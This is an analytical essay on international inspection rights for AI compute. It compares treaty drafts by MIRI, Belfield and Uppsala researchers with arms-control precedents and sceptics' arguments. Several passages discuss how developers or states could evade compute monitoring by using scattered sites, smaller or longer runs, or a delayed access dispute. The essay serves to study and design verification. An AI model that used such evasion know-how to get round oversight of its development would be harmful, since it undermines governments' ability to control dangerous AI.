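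For undeclared sites, the draft provides a challenge inspection:

1. A state requests an inspection, or the agency's own analysts identify a suspected site.
2. The agency's Executive Council, which has 15 members, votes on whether to go ahead.
3. The host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave.
4. Inspectors whom both the host and the requesting state have approved examine the site, and tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty.

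MIRI modelled this procedure on the CWC but reversed the voting rule. A CWC inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it, whereas an inspection under the MIRI draft needs the approval of a majority, or eight of 15 members. Eight members could therefore block an inspection by abstaining. If the draft used the CWC's rule, an inspection would go ahead if just four members declined to oppose it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats but no veto.

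The 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the five days a host can take under the CWC. In a day, an operator could not easily remove 29,000 chips from a data centre, but it could delete its logs and model weights. The deadline therefore suits a search for hidden hardware better than an investigation of what the hardware was used for.

A suspected state could also cause delay by rejecting inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, but this helps only if states cannot withdraw their approval once an inspection is requested. A state could receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changed the limit.

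The draft does not provide for managed access during these visits. It states no right for the host to shroud equipment or close a room, so the host must trust the inspectors to take "absolute care" with its secrets. Governments that use AI for military work would almost certainly demand more protection.

If the Council found a violation, it could require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. A state with credible evidence could also take such action alone, and the Council would review it afterwards. The notes to the draft cite the 2025 bombing of Natanz and Fordow, two declared Iranian enrichment sites, as an example of how concentrating equipment makes it easier to destroy. A government might see this as a reason not to declare its data centres.

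MIRI's later paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes an Executive Council that would begin with only the United States and China, because most advanced AI development takes place there. If the two-member council decided by majority, both members would have to vote in favour, so each could block any inspection of its own sites. The paper also supports separate verification by each government, which would matter more if the Council were deadlocked. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

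### Inspections as the last stage

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would start inspecting only in its fifth phase. Before that, national institutes would test models and share their methods, and governments would agree on common standards. The agency would then check whether companies had published what they promised, and would try out remote monitoring of chips.

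The eventual inspections would cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might check only a random selection of chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. Random selection works well because a cheat would have to tamper with many racks to hide a large training run. These checks would also reveal little about a company's code or models. Belfield considers even these limited inspections a distant goal, and notes that the IAEA took more than a decade to agree its model text for comprehensive safeguards.

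This is declared-site verification, and the agency would have no stated right to search for a data centre that a state had concealed. The proposal would still go further than an alternative Belfield describes, in which an international body would certify each country's regulation, as happens in civil aviation.

The proposal has a stronger penalty for states that refuse access. Under a companion "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. The penalty would not need a Security Council vote, and a state could not protect itself for long by stockpiling, since chips quickly become outdated. The state would also have few alternative suppliers, because one to three companies control many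 steps in the AI chip supply chain. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

However, Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of fears about espionage. Inspectors would then have no access to Chinese data centres. The threat to withhold chips would also be less effective against China, which already faces export controls and makes some of its own chips.

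### Auditors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspections," in which the United States and China would send human auditors into each other's leading AI laboratories. These inspections would be more intrusive than American monitoring of the factory gate at Votkinsk. The article argues that auditors could see a great deal because AI companies already monitor their own staff closely.

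Auditors who relied on a company's monitoring would also miss anything that monitoring did not cover, and METR and Redwood Research found such gaps at OpenAI. They would see nothing of a laboratory that a government had kept secret.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) also rely on auditing, arguing that limits on how companies develop and deploy advanced models can be verified, reported and independently audited. Much depends on whether the auditor has a right of access, as the European Commission does, or only an invitation, as METR does at Anthropic.

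### An alarm in place of an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, whose main tool would be a worldwide monitoring network. The organisation's inspectors would make routine visits to the most important facilities and respond to requests from member states. An anomaly in the data on computing would also trigger an inspection automatically, without a request from any government.

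One argument is that challenge inspections go unused when the suspected state has a powerful ally. Whether or not that is the main reason they go unused, triggering them automatically would help, because no government would have to take responsibility for the request.

The three researchers list four kinds of data for the network but do not say what would count as an anomaly. The triggers in this table are hypothetical.

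| Data | Possible trigger | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | An undeclared site draws a steady 10 MW day and night | A smelter or a cryptocurrency mine |
| Chip exports | More chips reach a country than it has declared | Late paperwork, or resale abroad |
| Cloud computing | One customer uses thousands of linked chips for weeks | Weather modelling, or training that the treaty allows |
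| Voluntary reports from data centres | The reports stop | A broken connection |

The suspected state controls some of this information. It can put pressure on its electricity companies, and a data centre that reports voluntarily can stop reporting. The treaty would therefore have to treat missing data as an anomaly, even though ordinary faults would then be flagged too.

### What the nuclear test ban does with its alarms

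The monitoring network in the Uppsala proposal comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty provides for 337 facilities around the world, including stations that detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles. The stations have picked up all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

The network's operator, an organisation in Vienna, analyses the signals and passes the results to member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion. An inspection can take place only if a member state requests it and at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council approve. Inspections are not yet available because the treaty has not entered into force. Several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

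The Uppsala design would therefore go well beyond the test-ban treaty on which it is modelled. The treaty's negotiators left the decision to governments even though their sensors were designed to detect one kind of event. Sensors for AI would have to distinguish a secret training run from a great deal of similar activity.

### False alarms

Suppose a network monitors 20,000 sites with steady electricity use, and five of them contain secret AI data centres. The inspectorate can choose between a sensitive alarm, which flags 1% of the other sites, and a strict one, which flags 0.05%.

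| Alarm | Secret sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4 of 5 | 200 | 2% |
| Strict | 2 of 5 | 10 | 17% |

With the sensitive alarm, inspectors would have to make 204 visits to find four secret sites. If all the sites were in one country, those visits would use up more than ten years of the number that MIRI's draft allows. With the strict alarm, inspectors would find two secret sites in 12 visits and miss three. A cheating state could also set off alarms at harmless sites to keep the inspectors busy.

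Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not discuss false alarms. The inspectorate could respond in steps, as the IAEA does when it finds an inconsistency in a state's declaration. It could first check the site against satellite images and sales records, then ask the government for an explanation, and send inspectors only if the question remained. This would remove most of the smelters from the list. But asking for an explanation would also warn a guilty government, and someone would have to decide whether the explanation was good enough. Each added step would make the trigger less automatic.

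False alarms would do less harm if visits were common and brief. An inspector may need only a few minutes to see that a building contains a paper mill. If the inspectorate also visited some sites at random, a visit would not imply suspicion. The system would then resemble complementary access at nuclear sites more than challenge inspection.

### Who sets the threshold

Statistics can show how many innocent sites a given threshold would flag, but governments have to decide how many visits to such sites they will accept in return for finding one more secret site. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same choice in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty needed inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. According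 to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from technical experts. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

An automatic trigger would move the political decision to the negotiations over the threshold. The advantage is that governments would choose a general rule before any particular country was under suspicion, and afterwards an inspection would be the default. However, a government with a secret site that used 8 MW could argue on apparently technical grounds for a threshold of 10 MW.

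States would also have to renegotiate the threshold regularly or let it become useless. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year as methods improve. If that continued, states would have to lower a 10 MW threshold to about 3.3 MW after one year and 1.1 MW after two to catch equally capable projects. Many more ordinary businesses use 1 MW than 10 MW, so the lower threshold would cause many more false alarms.

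Under MIRI's draft, the agency's Director-General could change certain technical limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The same rule for alarms would let experts act quickly while leaving the final decision with governments.

Even a well-chosen threshold would not get inspectors into a site that was closed to them, just as the snapback of UN sanctions did not get them into Iran's bombed sites.

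### The designs side by side

| Question | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Belfield | If Anyone Builds It, challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand access? | The inspectorate, member states or an automatic trigger | The agency, once states agree to inspections | The Executive Council, by majority vote |
| On what ground? | An anomaly, a request or a routine visit | Routine checking of common standards | Credible information about dangerous AI activities |
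| To what? | Major facilities and the source of an anomaly | The largest declared clusters, perhaps only random racks | Any suspected site |
| How soon? | Left open | Left open | Within 24 hours |
| What may be withheld? | Left open | Possibly everything except the selected chips or racks | Nothing specified |
| What follows refusal? | Left open | Loss of advanced chip imports | Sanctions, loss of hardware or protective actions, if the Council finds a violation |
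| Main models | The OPCW and the test-ban monitoring network | The IAEA and the NPT | The OPCW, the IAEA and the CWC's challenge inspection |

MIRI's draft is the only one with a worked-out right of access to undeclared sites. It would also require governments to give up the most, since it would ban large training runs as well as provide for inspections to detect them. A government that wanted inspections without the ban could combine Article X of the draft with much milder rules.

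### What governments have signed

In autumn 2026 several groups of governments called for more international oversight of AI. Their statements are political declarations, so they could not create a binding right of access.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) drew the widest support. Finland published it on 21 September, and by the next day leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the President of the European Commission had joined it. They called for companies to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI reached certain capability levels.

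Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the new body would "verify compliance", but the leaders' wording is weaker. An institution could enable verification by publishing test methods or training national officials, without sending inspectors. Stanciuc also noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

France joined five other governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in a declaration in Paris on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish results that are not sensitive. They also committed to independent third-party evaluation overseen by national authorities. Each government would thus oversee its own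 companies, as the EU and South Korea already do, but the commitment does not let one government check another.

Singapore has suggested a route to a binding agreement. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). States usually use such a convention to set general principles and institutions, then negotiate the details later, as they did for climate change. An inspection right would probably have to come in a later protocol.

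Balakrishnan added that the world might need a body with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA. The choice between these models matters because the ITU sets technical standards and has no inspectorate like the IAEA's.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres was among the leaders who backed the idea of an IAEA for AI in 2023, according to Belfield. UN members first all met specifically to discuss AI governance three years later, in Geneva in July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

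Britain did not sign the September call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement while the country chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, which are missing from the other initiatives. But "independent checks" could mean anything from a company hiring an auditor to an international inspection. G20 members also normally make political commitments, which they adopt by consensus.

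### The United States and China

The American government has rejected the kind of rules that an inspectorate would enforce. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His administration prefers voluntary commitments from companies, such as the September accord on independent auditors. If the United States did not join an agreement, inspectors would have no right of access to the data centres of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google there.

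In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and give developing countries a fairer share of the technology. A founding treaty limited to these aims would not give anyone the right to inspect data centres.

Balakrishnan thinks China's attitude to AI comes partly from its history. According to Garekar, China missed the industrial revolution, then endured a century of humiliation and "unequal treaties", and is determined not to fall behind again. If Balakrishnan is right, China would be especially likely to reject inspections that applied mainly to countries outside an American alliance. It might be more open to a treaty that placed equal duties on China and the United States, since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention despite its complaints about challenge inspection.

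Garekar also reported early efforts by the United States and China to set up a dialogue on AI safety. If that dialogue ever led to an inspection agreement, past practice suggests that the two countries would inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did, rather than give the task to a new agency.

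## The arguments that comparable rights cannot be built for AI

Sceptics doubt that any inspection right for AI could work, whether rival governments or a new agency sent the inspectors. Their case rests on five premises:

1. Inspectors need an object that everyone recognises, and AI has many uses and changes quickly.
2. Access that shows compliance also exposes secrets.
3. Prohibited work may be too small or too scattered to find.
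4. Inspectors may find it too late, because anyone who has a finished model can copy it in minutes.
5. The leading states will not agree to inspections.

Any one of these would settle the matter if it applied to every kind of access.

### An object inspectors can recognise

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Experts from either side could check the measurements against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent test that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

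Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or one built for cyberattacks. AI inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a substance. The rules would also become outdated sooner. The researchers think the CWC's inspection procedures have largely held up since 1997, but they expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months.

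The CWC also bans chemicals according to their purpose, so the contrast with AI is less sharp than this suggests. Its lists of chemicals give inspectors something definite to check, although they were late to include the Novichok agents. An AI agreement could use narrow technical rules in the same way. Baker and colleagues give the examples of requiring a model to use fewer than a set number of operations in training, or to score below a set level on a test of a particular risk. To check either rule, inspectors would have to identify the model, data and code that the developer used. Baker and colleagues accept that someone would still have to work out whether such rules reduce the danger. A model could pass every agreed test and still have a harmful ability that nobody had thought to test for.

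The lack of a recognised object to inspect rules out a right to certify that a model is safe, because nobody knows how to do that reliably. Inspectors could still have a right to count chips, check a training run or carry out an agreed test, although governments would have to keep paying experts to update the tests. The European Union gave the Commission access to models before there was an agreed way to measure how dangerous they are.

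### Transparency against security

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal that limits them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they rarely make one mainly because inspectors would learn more than whether the other side is complying. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because enough inspection would expose the cheating.

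They model two states, one that might build weapons and one that monitors it. If the model's discount for delay is left out, the first state will keep its promise when:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and d is the chance that the monitors detect work that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that the state would lose if caught. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the work.

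Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitors need at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need at least an 88% chance. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which is a problem for monitoring AI.

Inspection also has an upper limit, because inspectors may learn where a base is vulnerable or how few missiles it holds. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more from using this information than from keeping the deal. If that level corresponds to a 60% chance of detection in the example, the two states can agree on any chance of detection between 33% and 60% in the slower case, but no level of inspection satisfies both in the faster case.

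The danger exists even for a state with no banned weapons to hide. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

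The INF negotiations show that better design can reduce the risk of inspections exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later devised a sensor for one Soviet factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so visits would embarrass the armed forces without weakening them.

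Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect and report only whether a state is complying. The inspected state would have to trust that the third party was impartial and that its rival had not infiltrated it, and after Iraq many governments would doubt this. The theory is also easier to apply to past negotiations than to future ones, because the severity of the trade-off depends on what officials believe. The INF case shows that those beliefs can change within a few years.

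### Why states opened nuclear plants to inspectors

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They compare 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, looking at two features. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more other secrets an inspector might see.

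| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states rely on intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft: the "dead zone", with almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so other states could not verify its use without sending inspectors. Governments could accept these inspections because inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

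Spacecraft are the opposite case. By the 1970s, the same craft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and both armies and businesses used satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections might disclose too much. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology has a treaty limiting it, and that treaty has serious verification problems.

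Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They argue that military and civilian AI will look alike, so inspectors would need to see how a system works internally. But the same algorithms will be used in so many weapons and products that governments will refuse this access.

This argument is strong against letting a rival read a state's code, particularly its military code, but weaker against inspecting chips. AI was not among the 24 technologies, and the study left out components such as microprocessors and methods of production. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of what they left out would also be hard to distinguish and widely used, so they would probably be pessimistic about chips too. However, an inspector who counts chips or examines cables sees much less than one who reads code. The risk is also lower at a data centre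 that serves only commercial customers, because it holds fewer military secrets than one that an intelligence agency also uses.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend agreements on behaviour. States could, for example, agree not to use AI agents against each other's hospitals, and would monitor for attacks rather than inspect the models behind them. No one would have to enter a data centre, but states would detect a breach only after it had caused damage.

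### Separating the answer from the secret

Even monitoring from a distance can expose secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, thinks that efforts to monitor it could feed on themselves:

1. A state that fears spying restricts what the monitors can see.
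2. The restrictions leave the other state less sure of its compliance.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse.

AI could speed this up. An analyst with good software might use routine compliance reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips fail. A government also has to worry about what a rival could learn from stored reports a few years later, when the software is better. So more powerful monitoring tools can make an agreement harder to reach.

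Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitors would receive an answer about compliance that is technically separate from everything else, and the inspected state could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. This builds on what *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls "demonstrable control over information". By contrast, the technical body in MIRI's draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. This would reassure a government that distrusts the inspectorate, but also make every inspection a source of intelligence for its main rival.

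Researchers have only begun to test whether filtering works. According to Daley, researchers studying "minimal disclosure" recently measured how much information leaked in six limited verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He adds that success in these tasks does not show that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a determined government.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that would run in a sealed computing environment, read private code and answer a limited number of questions about it. The person asking would receive signed results but never see the code. If every answer were yes or no, 100 answers would reveal at most 100 bits. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from the answers. But a single answer can reveal a secret, such as whether a data centre does military work. The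 auditor could also be wrong or misled. METR's investigators took this risk when they used an OpenAI model to read transcripts.

Another approach is a mathematical proof that shows a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Ideally, checking the proof would also take much less work than repeating the computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites theoretical limits on such short checks for computations that rely on an outside source of answers. These limits apply even when nothing needs to be kept secret.

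*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would monitor the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world instead of the chips themselves. That would supply raw evidence of how the chips were used, but others would still have to work out whether the use was allowed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres.

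Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools will let governments and companies prove compliance without exposing their secrets. This seems a reasonable hope for commercial data centres, where the need for secrecy mainly adds cost and delay, as shrouding and random selection do for chemical inspectors. At a military site, a government may consider even a yes-or-no answer too revealing, which could prevent access altogether.

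### Small and scattered work

A right to enter undeclared sites is of little use if no one knows where they are, and satellites may miss a hidden data centre with 10,000 chips. Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

Some of this is a weakness in the rules, not the inspections. Daley points out that developers can now add capabilities to a model without another training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A developer who does this, or who trains a more dangerous model within the limit, has broken no rule on training compute, so better access for inspectors would not help.

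The nuclear record suggests that inspections can work without detecting everything. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear treaty and found that the strongest verification system in wide use for each had no known major failure. The IAEA's older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but in every case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. However, Baker could count only the failures that came to light, and few states are known to have attempted a serious violation. North Korea also went on to build nuclear weapons after its programme was discovered.

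AI inspectors would have fewer physical traces to follow and would depend more on people. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) could help find a hidden site. If each had a 30% chance of exposing the site, and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 66%. In practice they would overlap, so the chance would be lower.

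*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research into these methods could also become a guide for evaders. Daley suggests that experts with security clearances, or a panel both sides trust, could test the most sensitive methods and publish only their conclusions and the remaining uncertainty.

No access right could prove that a large country has no undeclared AI work, but such rights could make large secret projects slower and more expensive, because their owners would have to use scattered sites and trust more people. Small projects would probably escape, so a rule that depends on finding them should not rely on inspections. The difficulty of finding undeclared work would not affect checks on declared sites.

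### Detection in time to respond

During the INF talks, the American negotiator Paul Nitze set a standard for "effective verification" that US officials still use. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* says the standard requires a state to be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. US Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should also reveal patterns of smaller violations. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* explains that the standard does not require certainty and that how much verification is enough depends on the context.

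This standard is hard to meet for AI once training is over. Someone could send a trillion-weight model over a 10-gigabit connection in 27 minutes. An inspectorate that finds a prohibited model after it has been sent, in Daley's words, "provides information, not a warning".

The training itself takes much longer. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each week of noticing a secret run that lasts 100 days. They would have a 77% chance of noticing it before it ends, and a 72% chance of noticing it early enough if they need two weeks to respond. A developer could make the run less conspicuous by using a third as many chips for 300 days. But even if this cut the weekly chance to 3%, inspectors would have a 71% chance of noticing in time, because the run would last many more weeks.

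A long dispute about access would therefore matter more than the five days a host can take under the CWC. In 2020 Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of two sites for about seven months, twice the length of the 100-day run. Daley wants a rapid challenge procedure, penalties that states have agreed in advance, and chips that report on their work during training.

The response to a violation can also fail for political reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), discussing nuclear disarmament, noted that even perfect verification would leave the problem of stopping a state that had decided to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. No state has requested a challenge inspection, which fits this argument, though the United States did publicly accuse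 Sudan and impose sanctions.

If an inspection right's only purpose is to stop anyone from ever possessing a particular model, late detection defeats it. A right to look for training in progress could still work, provided governments are ready to act quickly. Later inspections would also have some value, because anyone who copies a model still needs many chips to run it for millions of users or thousands of agents, and inspectors could look for those chips.

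### Three inspections or seven

Daley uses the 1963 dispute over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year to introduce an argument by Nancy Gallagher, who wrote *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). Scientists can say how small an explosion their instruments will detect and how often they will raise a false alarm. According to Daley, Gallagher argues that politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

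Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and called any chance of it unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. *Politics of verification* says that both sides exaggerated in later debates. Supporters boasted that American satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents imagined terrifying violations. Most of the evidence was secret, so the public could not judge these claims.

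Coe and Vaynman agree that domestic politics matters, but they think hawks can block agreements only because the other side refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. The other side refuses, in their view, because those inspections would expose too much. If so, devices that protect secrets should make agreement much easier. Gallagher's explanation implies instead that opponents will find a new doubt each time engineers resolve an old one. The INF Treaty gives some support to both explanations, since the Americans designed a less revealing inspection and the Soviet leaders overruled their generals.

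States that deeply mistrust each other may disagree about inspection itself. According to SIPRI, the United States held during the Cold War that a promise to disarm meant nothing without controls, while the Soviet Union considered controls without disarmament to be espionage. China might raise the Soviet objection to an AI agreement that opened its data centres to inspectors but did not limit American AI.

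The present outlook for comparable rights is poor. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed international inspections of AI. Rakotoarimanga (2026) reports in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that New START, the last treaty that gave the United States and Russia binding transparency about each other's long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical ones do.

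Daley adds a reason specific to AI. If a country believes that a lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage, it has no interest in warning its rival of its own progress. The country that is behind would welcome such warnings, but it cannot get them on its own.

However, governments have changed their positions before. The Soviet Union rejected challenge inspections for years before accepting them in 1987. Analysts writing in War on the Rocks find that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Vaynman argues in her new book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Industry can also put pressure on governments. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for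 controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

How closely states agree to be watched depends on more than the danger of the weapon. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored treaties by how intensive their verification is. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, scored 36.5. The centre attributes the exceptions mainly to politics.

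Governments that are not ready for inspections could still prepare for them. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one. Washington and Moscow, for example, inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. Daley writes that scientists from several countries spent two decades developing methods later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty, but thinks AI researchers would have to work much faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly points out that nuclear safeguards took decades to build and still have gaps.

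For now, the leading states' refusal blocks any international inspection right that requires their consent, but it does not affect the powers that the EU, South Korea and others already have over companies. It is the only one of the five premises that a change of government could overturn.

### Hiring the inspectors

Even willing governments would have trouble recruiting AI inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Fewer private employers also compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors than for AI engineers.

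An inspectorate could pay specialists more. Hiring a hundred at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. A group of rich countries could afford that, though their diplomats might object to inspectors earning far more than they do. Many inspectors would not need such rare skills, because trained technicians can count chips, check seals and trace cables while a few specialists examine models and code.

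Keeping the specialists, and keeping them independent, may be harder. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years' service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses experienced people as a result. An AI inspector who left after seven years would probably join an AI company, knowing some of its competitors' secrets. Banning inspectors from such jobs for a few years would protect the secrets but make recruitment even harder. Without enough specialists, an inspectorate with the legal right to examine every advanced model might be able to examine only a few.
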